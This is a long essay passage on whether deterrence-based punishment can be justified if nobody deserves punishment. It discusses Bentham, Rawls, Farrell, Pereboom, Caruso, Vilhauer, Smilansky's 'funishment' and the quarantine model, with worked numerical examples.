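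None of these studies finds a saturation point. To find one, researchers would have to compare similar people who faced several levels of severity. The speeding study comes closest, since an $85 fine did little more than a $40 one, but it has only two fines, and the larger one did affect some trips. The 69-month figure from Italy comes from grouping people by the sentences they had already received, not by the penalties they faced next. Durlauf and Nagin mention a study in which the benefit of more imprisonment had almost disappeared in some states, including California, by the 1990s. But that study measured the number of prisoners and didn't separate deterrence from incapacitation. In a 2014 version of his drunk-driving paper, Hansen recommended that penalties keep rising with the driver's blood alcohol level, so he presumably didn't think that increases had stopped working.

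## Does preventing crime justify harming people who could not have done otherwise?

Suppose that imprisoning one bicycle thief for six months prevented twenty other thefts. Few real sentences seem to prevent nearly that much crime, but even this one might be unjust. Other people would have committed those twenty thefts, and if the thief could not have helped stealing the bicycle, he may reasonably ask why he should lose six months of his life to deter them.

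Jeremy Bentham accepted punishment only where it prevents something worse, so he would have compared its costs with its benefits. The first cost, according to *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, is the frustration of people who obey the law only from fear. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, a chapter of *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, lists the others as the dread of someone awaiting punishment, the pain of the punishment, and the distress of his friends and family. If everyone else's security is worth more than all these costs, Bentham would imprison the thief.

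A free will sceptic could accept this calculation, but Pereboom rejects it because it allows the state to harm some people severely, without their consent, whenever others gain enough.

### The use objection

The use objection is that punishing one person to deter others treats that person merely as a means. It comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always also treat people as ends in themselves. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the journey and is paid. The thief hasn't agreed to be punished, and his suffering protects other people's bicycles.

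Detaining a dangerous man also harms him for other people's benefit, but he is the danger. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros calls this eliminating a threat. General deterrence harms someone in order to influence other people. Tadros calls this manipulative use, and it is much harder to defend.

Even so, the objection isn't always decisive. Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, points out that most people accept taxing individuals to fund essential public services that benefit many others. Most also accept that the need to defend yourself can outweigh the objection. A prison sentence is too heavy a burden to count as a kind of tax, so self-defence is the more promising exception.

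### Punishing the innocent

A utilitarian also seems to have no firm reason to punish only the guilty. The philosopher E. F. Carritt imagined that a very cruel crime has become common and the police can't catch any of the criminals. Hanging an innocent man might then be the best way to stop it, provided everyone thought he was guilty. In the offending condition, wrongful punishment weakened deterrence because honest people faced a penalty too, but this effect wouldn't save Carritt's victim, because nobody would know he was honest.

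In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) replied that Carritt hadn't explained who would have the authority to punish innocent people. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the father will say that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father will say that it protects everyone else. Rawls thought that a judge must answer the first kind of question and a legislator the second. A legislator can have purely utilitarian reasons for setting up courts that look only at what the defendant did.

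A legislator who wanted to hang innocent people when it was useful would have to set up a different institution, which Rawls called "telishment". It would let senior judges arrange the conviction of an innocent man during a wave of similar crimes, after consulting the chief of police, a minister and a committee of the legislature. Rawls asked who would keep these officials in check, and how anyone could tell whether a convict was guilty or had been convicted only because it was useful. People would wonder whether they might be next. Punishment works rather like a price system, and telishment would be like one in which prices change at random. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian was very unlikely to approve of it.

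This is a good reply about institutions that people know of. Elzein cites supporting evidence that people are more willing to obey the law when they think the police and courts are fair. The reply is less helpful with an official who secretly frames one man, once. The rules forbid it, but a utilitarian official may wonder why he should follow them when breaking them would do more good. And if telishment did somehow work, Rawls's legislator would have to accept it, though most other people would still be horrified.

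Rawls also expected retributivists to accept his scheme. He reasoned that utilitarian laws would forbid only harmful acts, so retributivists could not deny that offenders deserve punishment without denying that those acts are wrong. A free will sceptic would reply that a theft can be wrong without the thief deserving to suffer for it.

### What desert would add

Desert deals with both problems. Carritt's innocent man doesn't deserve to hang, however useful hanging him would be. And if the thief deserves six months in prison, he has little ground for complaint when his sentence also deters other thieves. According to Pereboom, the philosopher Dana Nelkin has proposed combining the two ideas, so that deterrence is the state's reason for punishing and desert counts against the use objection. Pereboom suspects that many people who say they believe only in deterrence are relying on desert without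 noticing.

A sceptic can't use Nelkin's proposal, because its counterweight is basic desert, which sceptics reject. Saul Smilansky, who also doubts free will, would keep the belief in desert, partly because it protects innocent people. Pereboom replies that a practice kept for its good results gives us only the kind of desert that depends on a useful rule, and he doubts that it protects the innocent very well. Harming someone can be permissible even if he doesn't deserve it. If someone has secretly drugged a man and made him violent, the police may use a painful taser to stop him from killing anybody.

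That example shows only that the state may harm undeserving people in an emergency, which is less than Pereboom needs. A rule against punishing such people could still protect a defendant in court. Pereboom also cites Caruso's observation that wrongful convictions are common in the parts of the United States where belief in retribution is strong. Those places differ from others in many ways, and Pereboom accepts that they might have had even more wrongful convictions without that belief.

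### The right to defend, to threaten and to enforce

Most of us think the police may use the taser on the drugged man, though nobody thinks he deserves it. In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), the philosopher Daniel Farrell tries to justify deterrence by the same right of defence. He starts from a principle about who should bear a harm when somebody must. If a man knowingly and wrongfully forces you to choose between harming him and suffering harm yourself, you may harm him, provided that the harm is roughly proportional to what you avoid.

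This plainly covers hitting someone who is attacking you. Farrell argues that it also covers some punishment after the attack. Suppose a shopkeeper in a place without police faces a 10% risk of robbery each year. A man robs her, other people see that nothing happens to him, and her risk rises to 15%. Farrell counts a higher risk of harm as a harm, so the robber has again left her to choose between harming him and suffering harm herself. Farrell concludes that she may lock him up for six months if that would bring the risk back to 10%.

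But suppose that locking him up for two years would reduce her risk to 5%. The principle doesn't allow this, because he didn't cause the original 10% risk. Self-defence therefore supports special deterrence more easily than general deterrence. Stopping this robber from robbing her again deals with a danger he poses, but the principle lets her use him to frighten other robbers only to the extent that this undoes the extra danger he caused.

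A threat might allow the shopkeeper to do more, and if it works, nobody suffers. Farrell thinks we have a right to threaten people to stop them from doing what they have no right to do. The threat must be proportionate and aimed at the wrongdoers themselves, so the shopkeeper can't threaten a robber's children.

It is harder to justify carrying out a threat after it has failed to deter someone. Lawrence Alexander and Warren Quinn defended doing so by imagining machines that punish attackers automatically and that nobody can switch off. Such a machine lowers the risk to innocent people and harms only those who know about it and attack anyway. They argued that if we may install it, we may also threaten the same penalty ourselves and carry it out.

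Farrell objects that installing the machine is one act, but threatening and punishing are two, and each needs its own justification. He imagines two people alone on an island. One threatens to kill the other if attacked. The other attacks, fails, and has a complete change of heart. If there is conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again, killing him would protect nobody. Farrell thinks only some kind of retribution could justify killing him, even though it was right to make the threat.

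Farrell allows people to carry out a threat only when failing to do so would leave them less safe. If the shopkeeper had threatened robbers with two years and then released this one after six months, her next threat would be less believable. The robber might reply that she put her own credibility at stake, and that he shouldn't be punished to protect it. Farrell answers that if an upright person could make threats but never enforce them, people would soon stop believing her threats. Making and enforcing threats form a single strategy that shifts risk from innocent people to those who choose to wrong them. This permits somewhat more general deterrence than the right of defence alone, since anyone who saw her release the robber early might doubt her next threat. The penalty still can't be worse than what she would be allowed to do in direct self-defence to prevent the robbery.

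### Can a sceptic use the argument?

Pereboom thinks free will sceptics can accept a right of self-defence as readily as anyone else. But Farrell's first principle applies only to a wrongdoer who is morally responsible for the danger, so a sceptic would have to drop or weaken that condition to use it.

Many people would accept harming an innocent person in self-defence. Robert Nozick imagined someone trapped at the bottom of a well while an innocent man falls towards her. He will crush her unless she destroys him with a ray gun. Nozick suggested that she might be allowed to fire. Some philosophers disagree, but Elzein thinks that even they may accept harms short of killing. But if self-defence can justify harming the innocent, it no longer explains why courts should punish a thief and excuse a sleepwalker.

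Pereboom instead worries that self-defence may justify very little harm to someone already in custody. Suppose an intruder is trying to kill you, and you may knock him out. If he trips and you tie him up, hitting him would then be wrong, even if you had warned him that you would. Similarly, the state can usually protect people from a prisoner by holding him. Protecting people would justify detaining him, much as we quarantine people with dangerous diseases, but it wouldn't justify making him suffer.

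The golf club example is convincing about special deterrence, but nobody else is watching who could be deterred. Farrell's shopkeeper also has her robber safely locked up, but she is worried about the people outside. The example therefore doesn't defeat Farrell's argument for a small amount of general deterrence, and Pereboom accepts part of that argument.

### Pereboom's limited general deterrence

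If the state detains dangerous people, it should do so openly, and fear of detention will then deter others. Pereboom calls this "free" general deterrence, because it is a side effect of a policy that self-defence already justifies. He doubts that it is enough to prevent crimes such as embezzlement and market manipulation, which are often committed by wealthy people who are good at calculating risk. Protecting the public from a crooked trader may take no more than cancelling his licence, and Pereboom notes that such crimes are still fairly common in the United States despite much harsher penalties.

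Pereboom therefore proposes a "general deterrence prerogative". If special deterrence justifies some penalty for an offender, the state may impose a somewhat harsher one when this makes general deterrence substantially more effective or cheaper. The harsher penalty must still leave the offender able to live a reasonably flourishing life. Suppose an ankle bracelet would stop a particular shoplifter from stealing again. If the bracelet is as bad for him as a fine of 100, and shops catch one thief in twenty, other shoplifters face an expected penalty of only 5. Adding a fine of 900 raises it to 50. Pereboom would allow a fine like this, or perhaps a few months in prison, but he has a strong presumption against long imprisonment to deter others.

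He answers the use objection by arguing that the state can use an offender as a means without treating that person merely as a means. In his view, treating people as ends involves letting them develop their abilities and relationships. A life sentence in a typical American maximum-security prison prevents that, but a month in prison with education and help on release doesn't have to.

Elzein isn't persuaded. If you trick someone with a promise you don't intend to keep, you may be using him merely as a means, even though his life will go on much as before. The problem seems to be that he never consented, and the shoplifter hasn't consented to the fine either. Pereboom's limit on how much harm the state may do is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about using people.

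Tadros's argument doesn't depend on the harm being small. In his example, Fiordiligi sets a trolley rolling towards five people because he wants to see them die, and Dorabella can save them only by throwing him off a bridge into its path. Tadros thinks she may do so, even if scientists had manipulated Fiordiligi's brain so that he would start the trolley. Someone who has endangered five lives has a much stronger duty to save them than a bystander, and Dorabella would impose no more on him than that duty requires. Pereboom used to think it was wrong to throw the manipulated man off the bridge, but he changed his mind. The case is still closer to self-defence than to deterrence, because Fiordiligi himself created the threat.

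Pereboom extends this argument to other people's crimes by appealing to compensation. Suppose Zoë builds a fence to protect her garden, and Alice and Bob tear part of it down and trample the plants. She can reasonably expect them, rather than innocent neighbours, to repair the fence, whether or not they deserve the work. Someone who breaks his aunt's vase by accident should replace it, even if he wasn't careless. Pereboom thinks criminals as a group owe society something in return for making an expensive justice system necessary, and that this can justify a slightly harsher penalty.

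This helps to explain why the state may fine a shoplifter and not an innocent customer. The argument fits fines better than prison, because imprisoning someone costs more money and can count as repayment only if the deterrence is worth more than the imprisonment costs. The vase example also creates a problem, because if someone who has done nothing culpable can owe compensation, so can a person who commits a crime while insane. Tadros can reply that people who cause harm voluntarily owe more than those who cause it by accident, even if earlier causes determined what they did. A sceptic about free will would still have to explain why they owe more if nobody controls those causes.

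In earlier work, Pereboom ruled out general deterrence because of the use objection. *Free Will Skepticism, General Deterrence, and the "Use" Objection*, a 2019 chapter, criticises this position, arguing that the objection addresses only one part of a complex system and that general deterrence within a reasonably just legal system need not use people impermissibly. It proposes adding deterrent measures to the ones Pereboom favours, and his later view is much closer to this. The condition that the system be reasonably just matters because a state that has neglected someone all his life may have less right to make an example of him.

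### Less harmful ways to prevent crime

Elzein agrees that self-defence may outweigh the use objection, but thinks the state usually has trouble claiming self-defence. Most people accept harm in self-defence only when no similarly effective and less harmful option is available. In Nozick's well, the woman has time only to fire the ray gun. But suppose she works at the bottom of the well every day, below a windy mountain path from which people constantly fall. She could put up a fence, a net or a warning sign, but instead she kills dozens of people a day with the ray gun.

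A legislature is in a similar position, since it has years to decide how to prevent crime. Elzein lists measures that research has linked to lower crime or a lower risk of offending, including preschool programmes, protecting children from abuse, reducing their exposure to lead, and therapy for young offenders. A state that neglects these measures and keeps lengthening sentences can hardly call punishment a last resort. Detaining people who are already dangerous is easier to defend, because it is too late to improve their childhoods.

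The argument doesn't require the state to try everything else first. Wearing armour would reduce our risk of being stabbed, but nobody loses the right of self-defence by going out without it. Elzein doesn't think neglecting easy precautions removes the right either. She imagines someone who lives beside a laboratory whose drugs make blameless people violent, and who never shuts the front door. After injuring 99 intruders, this person may still fight off the hundredth, but the repeated failure to shut the door becomes a more and more serious wrong.

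So the argument is a stronger criticism of governments than of any particular sentence. Better preschools won't prevent many burglaries for ten or fifteen years, and a court has to decide what to do with a burglar now. They also wouldn't do much about Pereboom's rich embezzlers. But the argument does count against long sentences, because more reliable enforcement is also an alternative. If it deters as well as Nagin believes, the last few years of a long sentence are rarely necessary.

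### Hart on excuses

Bentham would excuse the insane because threats can't deter them, but Hart objected that punishing them might still deter sane people. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) states Hart's conclusion more generally: excuses don't follow from the overall aim of the law.

Hart separated the aim of punishment from the question of whom the state may punish. The aim can be to prevent crime, while fairness independently forbids punishing people who haven't broken the law or who had no fair opportunity to obey it. Unlike Rawls's solution, Hart's limit doesn't depend on telishment working badly.

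Whether a sceptic can borrow Hart's limit depends on what a fair opportunity is. If it requires that the thief could have chosen differently with everything else the same, then under determinism nobody has one. But Hart also valued excuses because they let people plan their lives. Where courts excuse accidents and madness, anyone who decides to obey the law can expect to stay out of prison. People have good reason to want that even if earlier causes settle what they decide. This gives the sceptic a reason to protect the innocent that doesn't depend on desert, but it doesn't show that the state may harm those who decide to break the law.

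### Managing people instead of addressing them

Someone might accept all these limits and still find deterrence insulting. Hegel compared it to raising a stick at a dog. He thought a threat manipulates a person through fear, whereas deserved punishment honours him as a rational being responsible for what he did. The philosopher Herbert Morris later defended a right to be punished. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such critics also object to reform, because treating offenders like patients fails to respect their autonomy.

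P. F. Strawson made a related complaint in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. When we resent someone, we treat them as a person who owes us a certain regard. We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see them as something to manage, cure or train. That is sometimes right, for instance when someone is severely ill. But Strawson thought that people who defend punishment only because it controls behaviour leave out the attitudes that make it a response to a person. He also doubted that a belief in determinism could or should make us give up those attitudes.

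Hegel's comparison with the dog isn't quite fair to the criminal law. Unlike a wall or a drug, a published penalty works only on people who can understand it and weigh it against their other reasons, and it leaves the decision to them. Still, a threat appeals to self-interest, and it would work just as well if the law were wicked. Hegel is partly right if the state never gives a thief any reason to obey except the threat of prison.

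Pereboom defends a kind of blame he calls moral protest, which means confronting someone with the wrong he has done without claiming that he deserves to suffer. The protest can aim to change his character or repair a relationship, and Pereboom thinks it should come with compassion. He reports informal surveys by Tadros in which most people thought it a greater misfortune for their child to commit a serious wrong and be rightly convicted than to be innocent and wrongly convicted of it. A court could protest against a theft in this way and also fine the thief. Strawson might say that protest without resentment is a poor substitute. That may be true, but most thieves would willingly give up a right to be punished, which makes it an odd kind of right.

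### Does determinism also rule out obligation?

All of these arguments assume that the state may do some things and may not do others. Haji (2021), in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, argues that determinism threatens this assumption too. The argument starts from two principles:

1. If someone ought to do something, he can do it.
2. If it is wrong to do something, one ought to refrain from it, and the other way round.

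If it was wrong to steal a bicycle, the thief ought to have refrained, which implies that he could have. But if determinism means that nobody can ever do otherwise, he couldn't have refrained, so the theft wasn't wrong. Haji concludes that under determinism no act is wrong, obligatory or even permissible.

Without free will, neither the thief nor the judge who sends him to prison could have done otherwise. Deterrence theories depend on it being permissible to punish someone to protect others, Tadros's theory depends on wrongdoers having duties, and quarantine theories depend on our having a right to protect ourselves. If Haji is right that permissibility, duties and rights all require the ability to do otherwise, these theories fail even if they give up blame.

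The argument seems to have a gap. Suppose a judge frees an innocent man, and earlier causes made this inevitable. The judge could do what he did, so the first principle doesn't show that he had no obligation to do it. To show that he had none, Haji seems to need the further principle that failing to do something can be wrong only if one is able to fail to do it. This principle is plausible and resembles his claim that people must be able to do whatever is permissible for them, but a critic could deny it.

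Sceptics have several answers. One is that many of them don't claim that determinism is true, so they needn't accept the conclusion. This answer is only partial, because Pereboom has acknowledged that partly random choices might not give us the kind of control that obligation requires either.

Others reject the first principle. Morris (2023), in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, describes two sets of experiments in which ordinary people said that someone ought to do something he couldn't do. Caruso took these results to suggest that "ought implies can" is a philosopher's invention. But when Kurthy and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with less ambiguous questions, the results reversed, at least where the person hadn't caused his own inability. The new results remove some of the support Caruso relied on, though surveys of ordinary usage can't settle whether "ought" implies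 "can".

Pereboom has suggested that telling someone "you ought not to steal" can be useful even under determinism. It may influence what the listener does next, and since he doesn't yet know what he will do, as far as he knows he can refrain. Morris replies that a useful statement needn't be true. He adds that if this looser sense of "can" is enough for obligation, compatibilists will ask why it isn't enough for moral responsibility.

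Haji himself thinks compatibilists should answer with a weaker sense of "can", such as the older compatibilists' "would have if he had wanted to". The case of Danielle and the blond dog is a problem for that definition, though perhaps not for better ones. A sceptic might accept the same answer and still deny desert. Pereboom's case of Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed to reason selfishly, is meant to show that someone isn't blameworthy if he isn't the ultimate source of what he does, whatever else he could have done. Obligation may not require this, because a rule against stealing can guide someone who had no part in making himself the person he is. Desert, however, is supposed to justify making him suffer for being that person. Sceptics who rest their case entirely on the inability to do otherwise can't separate obligation from desert so easily.

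If Haji's argument succeeds, imprisoning the thief was not permissible, but it was not wrong either. Morris notes that Haji still allows things to be good or bad under determinism. So people who accept the argument could think that theft and imprisonment are both bad and prefer laws that reduce both, although they could not say that the state ought to pass them.

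## How severe may punishment be if nobody deserves it?

People who believe in desert can look for the right severity by asking what the crime deserves. Free will sceptics need another way to set a lower limit, so that prison is unpleasant enough to deter people, and an upper limit, so that sentences don't include extra years that deter nobody. The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks they can't set the lower limit, because their own sense of justice would oblige them to turn prisons into luxury hotels.

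### Funishment

Smilansky set out the argument in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011). It concerns hard determinists but applies to anyone who thinks that criminals don't deserve to suffer. Society still has to keep dangerous people apart from everyone else, which is a great hardship for them. If they don't deserve that hardship, the state owes them compensation, just as it owes a landowner whose field it has taken for a road. Prisons would have to be secure but otherwise resemble "five-star hotels". In a review for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Kimberly Ferzan quotes Smilansky's view that "no effort and no expense should be spared".

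Smilansky uses the word "funishment" for confining offenders in places as pleasant as hotels. The more pleasant these places are, the less people would fear being sent there, and some would commit crimes to get in. Taxpayers would face more crime and pay more to house offenders. Smilansky concludes that hard determinism is self-defeating in practice.

In the offending condition, let m be what the compensation is worth to the offender. The severity of his punishment falls from s to s − m, so he offends when

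g > q(s − m)

The table uses the population whose gains ran evenly from 0 to 100, with a certainty of 0.2 and a severity of 400.

| Compensation (m) | Net severity (s − m) | Expected penalty | Share who offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 100 | 300 | 60 | 40% |
| 200 | 200 | 40 | 60% |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | −100 | −20 | 100% |

With full compensation, extra police don't deter crime, because the net penalty is zero however likely offenders are to be caught. In the last row, extra police would encourage crime, because offenders gain by being caught.

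Fair compensation would also be hard to calculate. Suppose the average prisoner loses 400, but a homeless man with no family loses only 200. If the state pays everyone 400, he is 200 better off each time a court convicts him. To avoid this, the state would have to find out what each prisoner had lost, and prisoners would have a reason to exaggerate.

Punishment deters people according to how severe they believe it is after any compensation, so compensation would not weaken deterrence if nobody knew about it. Bentham remarked that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as much, it would be folly or cruelty to hang a real one. But a government that secretly ran luxury prisons would have to deceive the whole country, and former prisoners would reveal the secret.

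A utilitarian could refuse to provide compensation that did more harm than good. Vilhauer explains in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers* why Smilansky rejects this answer. Sceptics usually object to punishment because they think it is unjust to make people suffer when they don't deserve it. If only results matter, there is no such injustice, and the debate about free will is irrelevant to ethics.

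### How much does the state owe?

Neil Levy (2012) argues in *Skepticism and Sanction* that sceptics don't have to compensate prisoners in full. He adds that even full compensation would cost far less than Smilansky thinks, and that a sceptic's justice system might be cheaper than the present one.

Pereboom and Caruso compare the prisoner with a cholera patient in quarantine. The patient doesn't deserve to be confined, and it would be unfair to deny her medical care to avoid a modest tax. But society only has to do what it can "within reasonable bounds" to make her safe for release. On this view, society owes a prisoner decent treatment and rehabilitation, but not luxury.

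Smilansky replied that two-star accommodation wouldn't deter people either. Pereboom points to Norway, where prisons are roughly that comfortable and crime and reoffending are much lower than in the United States. He admits that the reasons are complex, and a comparison between two countries has the same weaknesses as the old comparisons between American states. He also says his model includes fines and short prison terms as deterrents. For example, the threat of losing the money would presumably deter people from murdering a relative for an inheritance.

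In the later paper *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, Vilhauer (2024) argues that the Norwegian example misses Smilansky's point. Even a comfortable prison takes away a great deal of liberty, and Norway doesn't compensate people for that. Perhaps released prisoners who can never hold down a job again should have a trust fund. If so, it isn't obvious whether the fund should pay for necessities, comfort or luxury, though luxury might tempt people into crime.

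Norway therefore shows that a society can have mild prisons without high crime, but not that it could compensate prisoners in full. A sceptic needs a reason not to compensate them in full. Pereboom's claim that offenders owe society something for making a justice system necessary might be part of that reason, because the state could subtract that debt from what it owes them. But it would be a coincidence if the debt were exactly large enough to preserve deterrence.

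### What future prisoners would agree to

Vilhauer's reason is that prisoners would agree to the shortfall if they thought about it rationally. He separates what people deserve for their actions, which he thinks sceptics must reject, from what they deserve just by being persons. For instance, people keep the right to be presumed innocent however badly they behave, so this right doesn't depend on their actions.

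Vilhauer borrows a thought experiment from Rawls to work out what else people deserve as persons. People choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. Vilhauer adds that they can't assume they can stay out of prison by obeying the law, because that would assume the kind of control that sceptics deny.

In the earlier chapter, the choosers think they are as likely to be a punished person as a potential victim. Suppose a prisoner loses 400 units of well-being and a crime victim loses 1,000. If deterrence lowers each non-prisoner's risk of being a victim from 5% to 3%, each gains an average of 20 units. With one prisoner for every hundred people protected, a utilitarian would weigh the total benefit of 2,000 against the loss of 400 and support imprisonment. Vilhauer's chooser would compare one person's gain of 20 with one person's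 loss of 400 and reject it.

The choosers would still accept some imprisonment, because they fear that uncontrolled violence would destroy society. In the 2024 version, they assume they will certainly be convicted. Vilhauer argues that even then they would agree to imprison violent offenders, provided that prison is better than lawlessness and is needed to prevent it. They would reject the death penalty, which is no better than lawlessness for the person executed. For non-violent crimes, they would choose fines in proportion to wealth. They would also spend heavily on jobs, education and voluntary therapy, aiming to eventually abolish punishment.

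Their prisons would offer meaningful work, good healthcare and regular visits, and would keep deterrence just high enough to avoid giving people an incentive to offend, "but no higher". Prison need not be unpleasant in itself to deter, because deterrence depends on how prison compares with life outside. If jobs and public services improve life outside by 100 units, prison can improve by 100 units too and deter as much as before. Vilhauer would improve social conditions quickly and prisons slightly more slowly, and would fund research to find the point at which deterrence begins to weaken.

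Vilhauer sets aside the interests of victims, which may seem unfair. He argues that a state that imprisons someone harms him intentionally, whereas a state that fails to prevent a crime only allows harm. He wants to be especially sure that the people the state harms on purpose could accept the reasons for it. He concedes that he hasn't shown the arrangement to be fair to everyone else, and that counting their interests might justify harsher prisons and a lower standard of proof.

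A more technical problem is that he draws the line both at the level where prison is no longer an incentive and at the level that prevents society from collapsing, and these needn't be the same. In the population in the table, nobody wants to go to prison at a net severity of 50, but 90% of people still offend. A society can also survive with a lot more crime than most of its members would like. The contract gives a good reason for not compensating prisoners in full, but it doesn't settle exactly how large the shortfall should be.

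The agreement is also imaginary, and a real prisoner may object that he never made it. Vilhauer compares him with a friend whom a cult has enslaved and brainwashed into contentment. The friend can't think rationally now, but we may force him into therapy because he would agree to it if he could. This reasoning is less persuasive for prison, because therapy helps the friend, and Vilhauer accepts that punishment requires a stronger justification.

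### Detention as quarantine

Pereboom and Caruso start from self-defence. If the state may isolate someone with a deadly infection who did nothing to deserve it, they argue, it may also detain someone who is likely to kill. The state must use the mildest restriction that gives adequate protection. A persistent shoplifter might have to wear a monitoring device, but the state shouldn't detain him. Someone who drives through a stop sign might pay a small fine, which could rise if he kept doing it.

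The state must also try to make the people it detains safe for release. Pereboom and Caruso describe a programme in Vermont in which violent offenders reported the thoughts that led up to their crimes, and a group helped them spot the distortions. Of 28 men who took part, 50% later faced a new charge, compared with 71% of 96 men who did not take part. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

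Caruso calls the full version the public health-quarantine model. On this model, reducing poverty, abuse and untreated mental illness is better than detaining the people these conditions have made dangerous, just as clean water is better than a cholera ward. In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso also argues that prisoners should lose only their liberty and keep the right to vote, study and phone their families. The state could restrict a person's liberty only because of the danger that person poses, which rules out framing an innocent man or threatening an offender's children.

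The quarantine analogy guards against cruelty better than it guards against funishment. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, some commentators suggested paying people a substantial sum to stay in quarantine. Vilhauer points out that if the payments were high enough, very poor people might expose themselves to the virus on purpose. He calls an overly enjoyable quarantine "circustine". Quarantine therefore works only if it is unpleasant enough that people don't seek it, and keeping it that unpleasant has to be justified.

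Pereboom's "free" general deterrence, a side effect of detaining dangerous people, has a similar problem. Suppose a prison warden thinks it wrong to use prisoners to deter others, and then discovers that imprisoning them has this effect. Vilhauer argues that the warden has a reason to make the prison nicer. If he decides not to, the deterrence is no longer just a side effect.

The model also makes it hard to justify penalties for a man who murders his wife and is clearly no danger to anyone else. Pereboom thinks credible cases of this kind are extremely rare, and would use fines and perhaps a limited prison term. His later view allows this because it accepts some penalties whose purpose is to deter other people. Caruso accepts general deterrence only as a side effect of measures justified on other grounds, so the case is harder for him.

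### Corrado's theory of correction

Michael Corrado, another free will sceptic, would keep something much closer to ordinary punishment. *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections* (Lemos, 2024) describes his "correction" as short, harsh prison terms, with longer ones for repeat offenders. He thinks harshness is essential to correction as blows are to boxing, unlike the cutting in surgery, which a surgeon would avoid if there were another way to cure the patient. Correction is meant to teach offenders that they have broken the law and will suffer again if they carry on.

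Under Corrado's proposal, prisoners go home on a date they know in advance, whether or not they have reformed. Under the quarantine model, a prisoner must persuade state psychologists that he is safe. Corrado thinks that letting people decide for themselves whether to reform shows them more respect, and he warns that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used open-ended powers of detention to control their citizens.

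Since prisoners don't deserve their treatment, Corrado would also pay them compensation. This leads back to funishment. If a harsh month does a prisoner 100 units of harm and the compensation is worth 100 to him, a well-informed offender has nothing to fear. If it is worth only 60, the net severity is 40, and a milder month that does 40 units of harm, with no payment, should deter him equally well. Corrado could reply that people remember a harsh month more vividly than the cheque that follows it. That might be true of people who have been punished (special deterrence), but it is less likely to be true of someone who has only read about the policy.

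Corrado thinks rational, informed people would prefer to live under correction. Lemos isn't convinced, because such people might want the extra protection of a system that doesn't release anyone who is still dangerous. They might also dislike harsh prisons, though Lemos notes that Corrado's shorter terms and compensation partly make up for the harshness.

### Detention without a release date

Corrado's strongest complaint about quarantine is that it may never end. A sentence based on danger could keep a man who commits minor assaults in prison longer than a murderer who has reformed. Corrado calls this a "complete and unlimited surrender of autonomy to the state".

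Caruso replies that fixed sentences haven't protected Americans from dying in prison. One prisoner in seven is serving a life sentence or a term longer than he can expect to live. Caruso cites a Brennan Center for Justice study, which found that about 576,000 prisoners, 39% of the total, were in prison with little public safety reason. Most of them were non-violent offenders who could have received treatment, community service or probation instead. Older prisoners are also much less likely to reoffend, so a system based on danger would release many people whom a retributivist might keep in prison.

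Caruso would set a maximum of about twenty years, which the state could extend only by showing at regular intervals that the person was still a serious threat. Norway has a similar arrangement. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011, received 21 years, and the state can then add five years at a time. Caruso asks what a retributivist would do differently. Life without parole would be worse for Breivik. If parole were possible, a board would decide whether he was safe to release, much as it would under quarantine.

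That is a good answer about mass murderers, but it is less reassuring about people who have committed minor crimes, because a twenty-year limit does little to protect them. Their protection comes from the rule that the state must use the mildest restriction that works, which they have to trust officials to apply.

### Detention before a crime

If danger is what matters, the state seems to have no reason to wait for a crime. Pereboom and Caruso imagine someone who has unknowingly taken a drug that makes him virtually certain to commit murder within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to work. Almost everyone, including Corrado, would detain him for the week. Corrado's justification is that the drug stops the man from responding to reasons, and he doesn't want the state to detain people who are merely likely to offend.

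Caruso agrees in practice. He would give anyone who hasn't committed a crime a "presumption of harmlessness", and would let people who can respond to reasons remain free in practically all real cases. Tests for dangerousness are invasive and often wrong. Suppose that one person in a hundred will become violent, and that a test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the state tests 10,000 people, it will identify 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 495 harmless ones, so about five out of six people it detained would be harmless.

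A specific plan to hurt someone is better evidence than a brain scan. Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tanya Tarasoff. The therapist wanted him detained, but a supervisor overruled the therapist, and Poddar killed her. The Supreme Court of California held the therapist's employer liable because nobody had warned Tarasoff. Pereboom thinks she shouldn't have had to protect herself. He now supports detaining people like Poddar if they have a demonstrable intention to cause harm, a condition he takes from Corrado. The two theories have become quite similar on this question.

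### How sure must the state be?

Pereboom and Caruso discuss Lemos's argument that sceptics should allow criminal convictions on weaker evidence. If guilty people deserve punishment no more than innocent people do, it seems unfair for the guilty alone to bear the burden of preventing crime, and convicting more defendants might prevent more crime. Pereboom and Caruso reply that self-defence permits the state to restrict only people who pose a threat. They concede that the standard of proof might fall slightly, but say that milder treatment would compensate for this.

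That concession may be unnecessary. In Nurhan and Short's simulation, a lower standard of proof barely reduced crime but led courts to punish far more innocent people. Vilhauer argues that people who knew they were going to be accused of a crime would choose the highest standard that still allowed enough convictions to keep society going, and he thinks proof beyond reasonable doubt already is that standard.

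Caruso has since said that courts should keep their present standard of proof. But he argues that his overall case for detention needn't meet the high standard he demands of retributivists, since his model is not punitive and doesn't intend harm. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, disagrees. A dangerous person could be quarantined for decades, and it would be odd to require less certainty for this than for a retributivist's small fine. If mildness and good intentions were enough to lower the standard, they would also justify weaker evidence at trial, which Caruso doesn't want. Shaw thinks he should accept the high standard and argue that his model meets it.

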